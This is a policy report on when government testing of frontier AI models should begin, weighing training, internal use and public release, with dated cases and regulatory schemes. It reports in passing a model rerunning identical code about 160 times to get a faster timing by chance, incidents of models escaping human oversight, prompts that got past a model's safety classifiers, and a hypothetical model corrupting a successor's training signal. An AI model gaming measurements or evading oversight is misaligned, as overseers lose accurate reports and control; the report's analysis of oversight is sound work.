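# When mandatory government access to an AI model should begin: training, internal use or public release

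## The stages of a model's development and the forms of government access

Compelled access is an AI developer's legal duty to let the government, or a tester the government designates, examine a model. The US and UK governments already examine some models by agreement with the companies that build them, and lawmakers in several places have written or proposed duties that would not depend on a company's consent. Such a duty needs a triggering event, which can be training, the model's first use inside the company, or its public release. Months can separate these events, and during that time the model changes and the company may already be using it.

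### From planning to release

Before training a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, the developer decides how large a training run to attempt, reserves chips for it and gathers data. There is no model yet, so an outsider could examine only records of the plan, the chip allocation, the data sources and the results of smaller trial runs. Normally only the developer's staff see these, though the data center's operator knows that a large block of chips is in use.

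Pretraining comes next and usually takes most of the computing. The model learns to predict text from a very large body of data, and each step adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Along the way, engineers save copies called checkpoints, or "snapshots" in some companies' documents, which anyone with access to the developer's machines can load and test. A model fresh from pretraining is awkward to test because it continues text instead of following instructions, and may respond to a question with more questions. Still, training can give early signs of a model's capabilities. Anthropic, the US company behind the Claude models, wrote in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a document describing the model and its test results, that early indications in training had suggested very strong general capabilities.

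Post-training turns the model into an assistant or an agent that can carry out tasks. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards the better attempts. Developers also use this phase to teach the model to refuse harmful requests. Because many of the tasks involve operating software, a model can misbehave during post-training, before anyone has used it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes how the company paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning tasks on pre-release models for several weeks while it built an automated monitor for them. An examiner at this stage could therefore ask for a record of the model's behavior as well as the model itself, but both are on the developer's own systems.

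Safety testing runs alongside training and intensifies toward the end. According to the September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic tested multiple snapshots and based its final judgment on the release candidate and the trend leading up to it. Outsiders, including some who work for governments, also usually get their first access toward the end of training.

In the US, the government tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on leading models that remained unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Companies took part voluntarily, as *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* (2026) notes. The UK AI Security Institute, part of the Department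 for Science, Innovation and Technology, does similar work, also by agreement with developers. By contrast, the European Commission's AI Office has statutory authority to supervise general-purpose models under the EU AI Act.

Internal use starts when the developer's own staff rely on the model for real work. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) calls this internal deployment and defines it as making a system available for access or use exclusively within the organization that developed it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) distinguishes it from development, when a tool exists but is not yet operational. By this stage there is much more to examine, including the code the model has written and the permissions it holds. In-house versions often carry fewer safeguards than a public product and can do more, such as changing experimental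 code or launching training runs. Hardly anyone outside the developer can see this. Kwon and Casper point out that internal use generates none of the user reports, press coverage or independent research that a public product does.

Some models then go to selected partners before the public. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organizations for defensive cybersecurity work and withheld it from general sale because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. Partners in a limited release can query the model and report problems. After general release anyone can do this, although customers use the model with its safeguards in place and seldom learn what it would do without them. Development continues after general release, as when Anthropic followed Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026.

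A model may also never reach the last stages. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that Anthropic had no plans to release an internal model it called "Model 2", which its staff were using heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. The company told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it does not intend to release. Eadicicco reported on November 30, 2026, in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models.

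### Why the stages overlap

In practice, these stages overlap. Anthropic's staff got their first early version of Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, after a 24-hour internal review that the company had never required before. The system card, published in April, mostly covers a later, final snapshot, so employees were using one version while the company was still finishing another. Testing a model can also mean doing real work with it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists, under prerelease testing, software migrations that the company's engineers could not otherwise have completed.

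One model's internal use can be part of another's training. Model 2 generated data for its developer, and Anthropic's training mixes include synthetic data from other models. A rule that separates "training" from "use" has to account for models that are used to train other models.

Developers can turn one pretrained model into several versions by post-training it in different ways and putting different safeguards around each result. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Anthropic sells Fable to everyone and offers Mythos, with some safeguards relaxed, to vetted users. Developers also keep "helpful-only" versions, which lack the usual safeguards and comply with nearly any request. These versions are important for testing because refusals can lower a model's scores. This happened in some of the biological and chemical tests for Mythos 5.1, so Anthropic took several results from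 an earlier helpful-only snapshot, though even that version occasionally refused. Examiners may therefore test a different version from the one customers buy, and a law that grants access to "the model" should specify which versions it means.

### What a government can ask to see

The lightest form of access is notice that a model exists. It reveals little about the model, but without it an agency may not know whom to question. Kwon and Casper argue that regulators cannot independently and reliably determine which internal systems exist or what they can do.

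The next form of access is to documents and test results. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) shows that these can range from a bare assurance to full reports with transcripts. OpenAI gave a bare assurance when it told the independent evaluator METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own. Even with full reports, the examiner depends on tests that the developer chose and ran.

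Examiners with query access put their own questions to the model and study the answers. Researchers call this black-box access because the model's internal workings stay hidden. It can expose dangerous abilities before release, but no one can try every input, and a low score may mean only that the testers prompted the model badly. Testing a version without safeguards removes one source of error, because refusals no longer hide what the model can do. Developers frequently give CAISI such versions, but these are riskier to share. Charnock and colleagues note that a malicious evaluator could use one to help plan a cyberattack.

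Internal logs and staff interviews let a government examine the company rather than the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside auditors see training processes, compute allocation and governance records, and interview staff. The proposal concerns private auditors, but the same reasoning applies to a government. A model can cause harm even if it is never released, and testing it in isolation may miss how the company uses and guards it. At least some of these records exist. Anthropic has extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most internal use of its frontier agents, and its *Risk Report* (2026) describes that monitoring in detail.

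Access to the weights lets evaluators study the model's internal activity and retrain it to bring out hidden abilities. Charnock and colleagues judge that this white-box access enables the most accurate evaluations and carries the greatest security risk. Anyone with a leaked copy of the weights could run the model without the developer's controls. Evaluators can work without their own copy by using a restricted interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers.

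The most intrusive arrangement puts evaluators inside the company, where they can follow several models at once and notice things they would not have known to ask for. In September 2026 Anthropic said it would give outside evaluators permanent access to its safety practices (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). Even this arrangement has limits, as Brundage and colleagues consider the highest level of assurance they describe, at which auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, not yet feasible.

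This ranking is rough, since a week of staff interviews could expose more of a company's business than a month of tests run on a model's weights through a restricted interface.

### Timing, depth and the power to delay

When access starts, how deep it goes and whether the state may hold a model back are separate decisions, though people debating AI testing often treat them as one. A government could require notice on the first day of training and ask for nothing else until launch. Or it could wait until shortly before release (the voluntary US framework of June 2026 has a window of up to 30 days) and then ask for a version without safeguards. Early access need not be deep. Charnock and colleagues classify queries to mid-training checkpoints as black-box access, the same category as queries to a finished model.

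The starting date also depends on how long evaluators are given. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a set of commitments that developers can sign to show compliance with the AI Act, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. The UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators with one to three weeks can often find only obvious vulnerabilities. If the launch date is fixed, a longer evaluation has to start earlier, when the model is less finished. The version that evaluators receive 20 business days ahead may differ too much from the one the company releases.

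The power to delay a launch is separate from access, since an agency may be able to test a model for months without having the authority to stop its release. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), proposed legislation that would place evaluators inside laboratories and also let the government block risky training. Congress could adopt either measure without the other. The power to delay still affects timing, because if a launch must wait for a review's result, a review that starts late adds its full length to the schedule, while one that starts earlier can run as the developer finishes its own work.

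### An illustration: one invented model

The model below, "Heron", and its dates are invented. The dates show where each possible trigger would fall, but they aren't estimates of how long real stages last.

| Date in 2027 | What happens | Possible trigger |
|---|---|---|
| January 11 | The developer reserves chips and settles the training plan | Notice of a planned run |
| February 1 | Pretraining starts | Start of training |
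| March 13 | The run passes 10^26 operations, half its planned total | Compute threshold |
| April 22 | Pretraining ends and post-training starts | A set stage of training |
| May 10 | Engineers begin writing code with an early snapshot | First internal use |
| June 20 | A stronger snapshot replaces it while training continues | First internal use again, if the law treats the snapshot as a new model |
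| July 12 | Forty partner companies get access | Limited release |
| August 10 | Thirty days remain before the planned launch | Start of a 30-day review |
| September 9 | Heron goes on general sale | Release |
| November 4 | The developer ships an update with new weights | Release again, if the law treats the update as a new model |

When the 30-day review starts on August 10, the developer's engineers have been using Heron for 92 days. Heron reaches the compute threshold 58 days before their first use, when examiners could load a checkpoint but would find no working assistant. The start of the review also depends on how the law defines release. If the law counted the partner launch as release, the review would start on June 12, 59 days sooner. If the developer decided in late June to keep Heron in-house, as Anthropic did with Model 2, the last four rows of the table would no longer apply.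 The engineers would keep using the model, but a duty tied to release would never begin.

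## Access that begins shortly before public release

Most existing and proposed schemes for government testing of AI models time access relative to the release date. After deciding that a model is ready to sell and picking a launch date, the developer notifies the government and hands over the finished or nearly finished model, ideally in two versions, one with the safeguards customers will encounter and one without. Testers work on it for a set period, usually a few weeks, and report what they find. The developer then fixes what it can and releases the model.

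Anthropic's launch of Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026 roughly followed this pattern, although no law required it. The company doubled the number of people working on the model's safeguards in the month before launch, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). In the final weeks, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and several private organizations joined Anthropic's teams in trying to break those safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) puts the combined effort at thousands of hours.

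If a law sets the testing period by counting back from the launch date, a developer that moves its launch up by two weeks also cuts testing by two weeks. Lawmakers can prevent this by barring the launch until a fixed number of days after the handover, or until a reviewer approves. Either rule gives the state some power to delay a launch.

### Which event each scheme uses

CAISI's agreements with developers, including those it signed in 2026, are the current American example of this approach. Sexton (2026) writes in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, that companies can voluntarily submit models for evaluation "prior to release" and can leave the arrangement at any time. CAISI has tested unreleased models, so access can start early in practice. But CAISI can test a model that its developer plans to keep in-house only if the developer offers it. Anthropic made a similar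 pledge on June 30. For models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, it promised government partners early access to the models and their safeguards "before broad release", along with technical staff to help with the tests.

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed on June 2, 2026, ties access to an earlier event than public release. Its official text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), calls for a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access for up to 30 days before a planned release "to other trusted partners". The law firm HSF Kramer summarizes this as access before public release, but partners often get a model well before the public does. For the invented model Heron, counting back from the partner release instead of the public release moves the start of a 30-day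 window from August 10 to June 12.

The length of the window was disputed. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, reports that a rejected draft from May allowed up to 90 days and that some in the industry wanted 14. For Heron, a window starting 14 days before partner access would open on June 28, seven weeks after engineers began working with the model. A 90-day window would open on April 13, nine days before pretraining ended. A long enough release window would therefore start during training, at least for a developer that works quickly, and testers would spend the first part of it on a model that could not yet follow instructions.

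The order applies only to "covered frontier models", which the director of the National Security Agency designates using classified tests of hacking ability. A model that was dangerous in biology but mediocre at hacking would fall outside the definition. Forrest (2026), in *When Models Are so Capable They Can’t Be Released*, notes that the government may never publish the benchmarks, in which case a developer could not tell on its own whether its model qualifies. The order lets developers ask about models "under development", which is the earliest stage it provides for, but the developer has to take the first step. The order does not address a company's use of its own model, and a separate clause bars reading the section as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance.

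Officials finished the framework in August 2026 but did not publish it, as CBS News reported that September in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether it goes further than the order does on internal use.

China's 2023 Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services are already binding and apply to services offered "to the public" in mainland China. Providers whose services could influence public opinion or mobilize people must complete a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities. Regulators can also inspect a provider, which must then explain its training data, labeling rules and algorithms. Article 2 expressly exempts companies and research bodies that develop or apply generative AI without offering it to the domestic public. A Chinese company could therefore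 use its strongest model internally for a year, or sell it only abroad, without having any duties to the regulator under these measures.

In the US Senate, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would set up a testing program in the Department of Energy and forbid developers to deploy an advanced system unless they take part. The bill defines "deploy" as releasing, selling or otherwise providing access to a system "outside the custody" of its developer. This covers limited releases to partners as well as public launches, but not use by the developer's own staff. However, the bill would require developers to hand over materials on request, including code and model weights, and does not make this duty conditional on deployment. The department could try to request materials before deployment, but nothing in the bill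 would alert it that there was anything to request.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, 2026, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the bill as a full licensing regime, in which an advanced model needs approval before its developer can release it. Independent verification organizations, private bodies that check developers' safety work, would examine the models. The paper contrasts the MONITOR Act with the SAFE AI Act, under which government evaluators would test models before internal or external deployment.

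Sexton's proposal for Third Way is the fullest argument for mandatory vetting before release. Any company that wants to release a frontier model in the United States would have to submit it to a comprehensive independent evaluation of whether it is safe to release. CAISI or licensed private verifiers could do the evaluation, and defenders of critical infrastructure would get approved models first. Sexton also wants safety evaluations to run continuously during development, but the memo sets no starting date for them, and a company would have to stop and wait only at launch.

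| Scheme | Status in December 2026 | Event that access or review precedes | A model used only in-house |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | Operating, voluntary | Release | Tested only if the developer offers it |
| Executive Order 14409 | In force, voluntary | Access for trusted partners | No provision; the developer may ask about a model under development |
| China's Interim Measures | In force, binding | Service to the public in mainland China | Exempt |
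| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Senate bill | Any access outside the developer's custody | No bar on use; officials could request materials |
| MONITOR Act | Senate bill | Release | Approval attaches to release |
| Third Way's proposal | Think-tank memo | Release to the public | Continuous evaluation urged, with no fixed start |

### The case for waiting until release

A company cannot sell a model in secret, so a regulator can learn whether a developer skipped its review by comparing the products on sale with the reviews on file. Competitors and customers will do some of that checking unasked. Release also has a date, which makes a late filing easy to prove. The start of internal use leaves no such public trace, as Kwon and Casper observed, so a rule based on it depends much more on the developer's honesty or on inspections.

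Testing shortly before release also means testing something close to the final product. Post-training keeps changing a model almost until launch, so an evaluation of an early snapshot may miss an ability that appears later or record a fault that the developer was about to remove. Results from testing the release candidate apply to the model customers will use, provided the developer doesn't alter it afterward.

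The advantage is greatest for testing safeguards. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, and Anthropic judged Fable fit for general sale because of the protection around it. Much of that protection consists of classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests or answers that look harmful. Anthropic was still adding people to this work in the last month before release. An examiner who tested the model early in the spring could have learned how well it broke into software, but not how hard it would be for a customer to make it do so. A government concerned about misuse by customers needs to know both.

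Some evidence suggests that a few weeks is long enough to repair a safeguard. After the government raised a way around Fable's classifiers in June, Anthropic took less than three weeks to train a new classifier and have CAISI test it. According to the company, the new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, though it also refuses more harmless coding requests. If testers had found the same gap at the start of a 30-day window, it could have been fixed without delaying the launch. A fault in the model's own behavior could be much harder to correct in that time, since it might require more training and then another round of tests.

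Starting access shortly before release also suits a small agency. CAISI's budget is $15 million, which Sexton considers too little even for systematic testing before release; the memo recommends at least $100 million a year. Anthropic released Mythos Preview in April 2026, Fable 5 in June, Fable 5.1 in September and Fable 5.2 in November. Reviewing each release would have meant four reviews in about seven months for one line of models at one company. Each model also passed through many more snapshots during training, and an agency that tried to examine every snapshot would probably be stretched too thin to examine any of them well.

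Little is lost by waiting until shortly before public release when the risk is that someone will misuse the model. Someone who wants to use a model to design a pathogen or break into a hospital's network first needs access to it. Before release, unless the model is stolen, only employees and partners whom the developer can identify have that access. The period before release can also help defenders. The executive order would let the government help choose partners for early access, so that those who run critical systems can repair the kind of flaws Mythos Preview found before attackers have the same tool.

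Sexton also argues that the United States vets cars, medicines and nuclear technology before they reach the public, and should do the same with AI. The comparison supports compulsory review, but it is less helpful on when review should begin. A US drug company generally needs federal clearance before its first trial in people, years before it sells anything, and the builder of a nuclear power plant normally needs a permit before construction. In both cases regulators step in early because the product can do harm before anyone buys it. The case for a release trigger depends mainly on whether an AI model can also do harm before it is released.

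### Acting after release: the June 2026 order

A government could also wait to intervene until something goes wrong after a launch. The United States did this with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, intervening three days after their release, and the episode is the best available test of this approach.

Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. on June 12, 2026. It required a license "prior to the export, re-export, or transfer" of the two models. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reproduced this wording from Bloomberg's copy. The letter treated giving a foreign national access as an export, even inside the United States. HSF Kramer reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it switched both models off for every customer.

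A report from Amazon researchers led to the controls. They had found prompts that got past Fable's safeguards and led the model to identify software flaws, and in one case to write code to exploit a flaw. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. On June 26 the Commerce Department allowed more than 100 American institutions to use Mythos 5, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported, and on June 30 it lifted the remaining controls on both models.

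The government had tested Fable's safeguards before launch, so lack of early access doesn't explain what happened. According to Sexton, the warning went to administration officials who had taken no part in those tests. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that the order had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to. A longer testing window would not obviously have changed this. With a rule about who weighs the testers' findings, and by what date, the argument might have taken place before customers depended on the product.

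Acting after release disrupted existing users. According to Anthropic, the order withdrew a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. One customer, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued. The order was also enforceable at short notice only because the models ran on servers that Anthropic and its cloud partners controlled. Forrest warns that action after release will not always succeed, particularly with open models. Once a developer has published a model's weights, people can keep copies even if the government orders the developer to withdraw the model. For such models, a review before release may be the last one that can lead to effective action.

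Commerce's legal basis was also doubtful. The department had long held that remote use of cloud software is not an export, and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three advisory opinions to that effect that are still on the department's website. A pending bill in Congress would give Commerce authority over remote access, which suggests that it may not already have that authority.

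The order applied to only some of Anthropic's own staff. It barred "foreign national Anthropic employees" from both models, wherever they worked. The definition it relied on leaves out US citizens and lawful residents, according to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, so the order did not restrict them. Anthropic did not say in either of its announcements whether those employees kept using the models while customers could not. The June 26 letter let the company's foreign staff use Mythos 5 again after two weeks, but the restrictions on Fable 5 lasted until June 30.

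The export theory may be stronger for use inside the company than for public use. A customer who types a question never sees the model's weights, and the Harvard Law Review essay calls it a considerable stretch to treat the exchange as a release of technology. Giving employees direct access to the weights probably does count as one. Mayer Brown likewise notes that a broad reading could require licenses for foreign staff who build or maintain AI systems. This reasoning doesn't depend on a launch, so export control might reach a model before public release. But it applies to employees according to their nationality and immigration status, and it doesn't let officials examine the model or the work it is doing.

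Within weeks the government again acted before a release. OpenAI had shown officials its next models, and on June 26, at their request, it gave GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with them. HSF Kramer concludes that the threat of sudden export controls makes it risky for a developer to stay out of the voluntary framework. That threat works much like a requirement to take part for a company planning a launch, but it has less force over a model the company doesn't plan to launch, because there are no sales to interrupt.

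### Models that come out late or never

A model kept in-house, such as Anthropic's Model 2, would not trigger government testing under any scheme tied to outside access. If the company later decided to release it, testing would begin a few weeks before launch, however long the model had been in use internally. Delaying a launch also postpones testing, though for less time. If Heron's developer put off both its partner launch and its general sale by 60 days, a 30-day window tied to either would also open 60 days later, and only the engineers would have the model for those extra two months.

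When a company holds a model back out of caution, as Anthropic did when it paused general releases, a duty tied to general release would also delay the government's access to whatever the company was using in the meantime. Officials would see less at a time when the developer thought the risks had grown.

A duty tied to public release would have missed Mythos Preview, the model that did most to alarm Washington. The executive order's wording would have covered it, because partners got access. Anthropic announced the model on April 7. If partner access began that day and the order had already been in force, the 30-day window would have opened on March 8 at the earliest, 12 days after the company's staff received their first version. Counting from partner access would have closed most of the gap between staff access and government access in this case, because partners got the model soon after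 staff did. It would not help with a model that is never shared with partners.

A demanding release review could also encourage companies to keep models in-house. A developer can profit from a model it never sells by having it write code, run experiments or generate training data for a successor. Only the successor would go through review before launch. Anthropic said it withheld Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability, and there is no known case of a company keeping a model private to avoid testing. But most of the compulsory schemes are still bills, so companies have had few requirements to avoid.

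Some advocates have asked Congress to start government access earlier. In a letter dated September 16, 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute called for more examination of models before companies deploy them, "both internally and externally" (ARI, 2026). They cited incidents that summer in which AI models had escaped human oversight, and complained that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. A review scheduled around the launch would have come too late to address those incidents.

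## How long developers use models before release, and for what

A review that starts shortly before release cannot cover what the developer did with the model before the reviewers arrived. How much it misses depends on the pre-release interval, the time from a model's first internal use to its release. Developers announce when they release a model but often don't say when they began using it internally. METR, in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), criticized AI companies for developing models in secret and announcing them only at release.

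### Dated cases

Among the leading models of 2026, Claude Mythos Preview has the clearest dates. Anthropic's staff got their first version on February 24, 42 days before April 7, when the company announced access for partners and published the model's *System Card* (2026). Anthropic did not put Mythos Preview on general sale. The first model of its class that anyone could buy was Fable 5, which eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude 'Fable 5' Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners* (2026) dates to June 9, 105 days after staff began using Mythos Preview. The relevant interval would have been 42 days for a law that counts back from partner access. The 105-day figure is closer for a law tied to general release, although it spans two different models.

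The interval for Fable 5 alone is less certain. Anthropic reported "extensive internal use during the pre-release period" but did not date that use. On April 7 the company called Mythos Preview its most capable model, and Mythos 5, which shares Fable 5's weights, later scored modestly higher. If no version of Mythos 5 had overtaken Mythos Preview by April 7, staff had a version stronger than Mythos Preview for at most 63 days before launch. They could have used a weaker early snapshot for longer.

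Anthropic's staff probably had Fable 5.1 for between two weeks and three months before it went on sale on September 1, 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model lists a knowledge cutoff of June 2026, so Anthropic was still training it on new text that month, and staff could have used a version with that knowledge for at most 92 days before release. The *System Card* also reports that METR had access for 10 business days before launch, so a testable version existed by about August 18. Anthropic wrote that its staff used the model extensively in their day-to-day research and engineering before the release.

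The dates when internal use began are harder to find for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave Astra to a limited set of organizations on September 3, 2026 and promised paying customers access "in the coming days". A review tied to Astra's limited release would have started only days before one tied to its general release. Neither date shows how long OpenAI's staff had been using the model.

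Older cases show much longer gaps. OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 in August 2022 and released the model in March 2023, after about six months of safety research, risk assessment and further changes. The company kept o1, its first reasoning model, secret for 10 months, according to *How useful is the information you get*, a piece from the AI safety research group Redwood Research.

| Model | Start | End | Interval | Basis |
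|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | End of pretraining, August 2022 | General release, March 2023 | About 7 months | Start marks training, not internal use |
| Mythos Preview | First staff version, February 24, 2026 | Partner access, April 7 | 42 days | Anthropic disclosed both dates |
| Mythos Preview, then Fable 5 | First staff version, February 24, 2026 | General release of Fable 5, June 9 | 105 days | Disclosed dates, two models |
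| Fable 5 | Perhaps after April 7, 2026 | General release, June 9 | Perhaps 63 days or less | Inferred from capability claims |
| Fable 5.1 | June 2026 at the earliest | General release, September 1 | 92 days or less | Inferred from knowledge cutoff |
| Model 2 | In use by August 2026 | No release planned | No end date | Anthropic's stated plans |

Outside estimates are vaguer. Acharya and Delaney wrote in *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems* (2025), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, that developers use the most powerful systems internally "for months" before release. The report's summary gives neither a number nor a method. They repeated the claim in AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), where the months include safety testing, refinement and ordinary work, so the two publications amount to one informed judgment. Their estimate fits the older OpenAI cases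 well, while Mythos Preview, at six weeks, falls at the low end.

Some outsiders have tried to estimate the time from training to release using executives' remarks. In January 2025 Amodei wrote that Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to 12 months earlier. Anthropic had released two versions under that name, one about seven months before the remark and the other about three. The gap was therefore about two to five months if Amodei meant the first version, and about six to nine if he meant the second.

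### Is the interval shrinking?

Developers probably now wait less time before releasing models they intend to sell. Redwood Research observes that they tend to release models fairly soon after training and testing them, and attributes this largely to competition. Leads have also become shorter. GPT-4 topped a capability index kept by the research group Epoch AI for roughly a year after its release, but the second-longest lead, o1's, lasted a little over three months. A developer that waited seven months today could find its model outclassed before release.

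In remarks that Willison (2026) reproduced on June 26, the policy analyst Dean Ball argued that each week of delay in releasing a frontier model costs its developer revenue. He said developers recover much of a model's training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and margins fall.

The intervals of seven months for GPT-4 and 42 days for Mythos Preview are weaker evidence of a steep fall than they look, because the first starts at the end of pretraining and the second starts when staff received a working version. Mythos Preview's interval would probably be longer than 42 days if it were also measured from the end of pretraining. No developer has published a series of first-use dates that would show whether there is a trend.

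Several decisions in 2026 also lengthened the wait before public release. *Beware delaying public deployment* lists Anthropic's choice to hold back Mythos, the export controls on Fable and the government's restriction of GPT-5.6. The paper argues that such delays can widen the gap between the models companies have and those the public has, unless the developer slows its internal work too.

Developers may keep models that are good at AI research in-house longest, because selling them would help competitors. In the interview study *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 researchers clearly addressed whether companies would release such models. Half expected companies to keep them internal, and 20% expected public release. These are forecasts from a small group, and participants also named pressures toward release, including the need for revenue and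 a culture of boasting about capabilities.

One participant described a middle course in which a company trains a large model, never releases it, and distills it into cheaper models for customers by training smaller models to imitate it. The company could release the smaller models within weeks of finishing them, and so appear to have a short pre-release interval, while using the large model internally indefinitely. An average interval calculated from released models would leave out the large one.

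### What the models do in that time

Writing software is the best-documented use. In late 2024 Google used AI to generate more than a quarter of its new code, and its engineers had an internal-only coding assistant, Gemini for Google, trained on the company's proprietary data. Kwon and Casper cite a later statement by Amodei that AI generated about 90% of Anthropic's internal code. The companies may count differently, and neither percentage measures how much of the thinking behind the code came from a model.

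Developers also use models to build other models. OpenAI told Axios that other models had played a significant role in supervising Astra's training, a first for the company. Amodei has described Claude as "playing this very active role in designing the next Claude". According to *AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks*, companies also have unreleased models write security-critical code and analyze the results of safety tests. A model may therefore influence the evidence its developer later shows to a government.

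Models can also do much of a research project on their own. Anthropic gave outside testers an early snapshot of Mythos Preview, which they tried on an unpublished machine learning task. It rediscovered four of the task's five key insights, while the company's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, found two. Trials with a simplified version of the task suggested that an experienced research engineer would need between several days and a week to devise, test and implement what Mythos Preview found. But the model misjudged the quality of its own ideas, ran short of time and missed the last insight. The task also gave clear and fairly fast feedback, which suits current models but is missing from many AI research tasks. In METR's tests, Mythos 5.1 likewise did very well in a contest to train a small language model quickly, but fell short of experts at open-ended research and conceptual argument.

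How much all this speeds up AI development is harder to measure. In the spring, Anthropic surveyed technical staff about Mythos Preview, and on average they reported about a fourfold gain in productivity over working without AI. But Anthropic estimated that overall progress had less than doubled in speed. Researchers still need computing power to test their ideas at scale, so faster coding leaves them waiting for experiments. The company estimated that doubling the pace through higher staff productivity would take a gain roughly ten times larger than staff reported. METR later suspected that even the fourfold figure was too high.

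Anthropic checked several early claims that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own. The contributions were real, but they were smaller than staff had first thought or of a different kind, and in some cases the model had reliably carried out a plan that a person had specified. In a survey of 18 people, one said the model was already a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher or engineer. Staff also caught the model rerunning identical code about 160 times to get a faster timing by chance.

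In September Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 was not close to replacing its researchers and engineers, especially the senior ones, and it saw no sustained doubling of its research pace that it could attribute to AI. The company's capability index, which combines many benchmark results into one score, had jumped with Mythos Preview, but later models' scores suggested a one-time rise rather than a lasting increase in the rate of improvement.

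METR's result in the training-speed contest, which Anthropic published alongside its own findings, is some evidence to the contrary, because it was consistent with an above-trend gain in specific skills that matter for AI research. But METR suspected that those skills alone would not be enough for full automation or a drastic acceleration.

AI could be doing a growing share of the work even while the pace of progress stays steady, if each advance is harder to find than the last. Anthropic wrote that internal use of recent models had been a key factor in maintaining its rate of progress. It also saw early signs of possible acceleration, but acknowledged that its indicators lag and would not reliably show a very recent change. It removed many of these indicators from the public version of its August risk report because it considered them too sensitive. A government that relied on published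 documents would learn about an acceleration late, if at all.

Testing a released product may not reveal how its developer used the model before release. Anthropic released Fable 5 with classifiers that block requests for help with frontier AI development, such as building pretraining pipelines or systems that spread training across many chips, because it worried about speeding up other developers that might lack comparable safeguards. Its own researchers had used the underlying model extensively before launch.

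### How an unsold model affects later ones

Kwon and Casper describe internal use as "upstream" of released systems. An unreleased model's work reaches the public through any successor it helps to train. If the model scored the successor's answers and introduced a subtle error into the scoring, the successor could learn from that error millions of times before anyone outside the company saw either model.

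A government that tested the successor shortly before launch might notice a strange behavior but would struggle to trace its source, because the training run would be over and the developer might have stopped using the older model. Correcting the fault could mean repeating months of work. If examiners had access to the older model and its logs while it was helping with training, they could at least ask who had checked its output.

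A model's effect on the pace of development also shows up late. When Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview in April, it could measure how quickly its models had improved up to that point, but that improvement came from people and earlier models. Anthropic noted that it could not yet observe what Mythos Preview would contribute to later ones. Similarly, reviewers at launch can test whether a model is good at research tasks, but they can measure its full contribution only after its successors exist.

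If models contribute little to research, reviewing them late loses little on this count. Anthropic's finding of no sustained doubling in pace fits that view better than METR's contest result does. This argument for early access depends partly on how much models will contribute in the future. Kwon and Casper record that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has set a goal of "a true automated AI researcher by March of 2028". A company that met that goal would be doing much more with its models out of public view.

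### The share of internal use that a review misses

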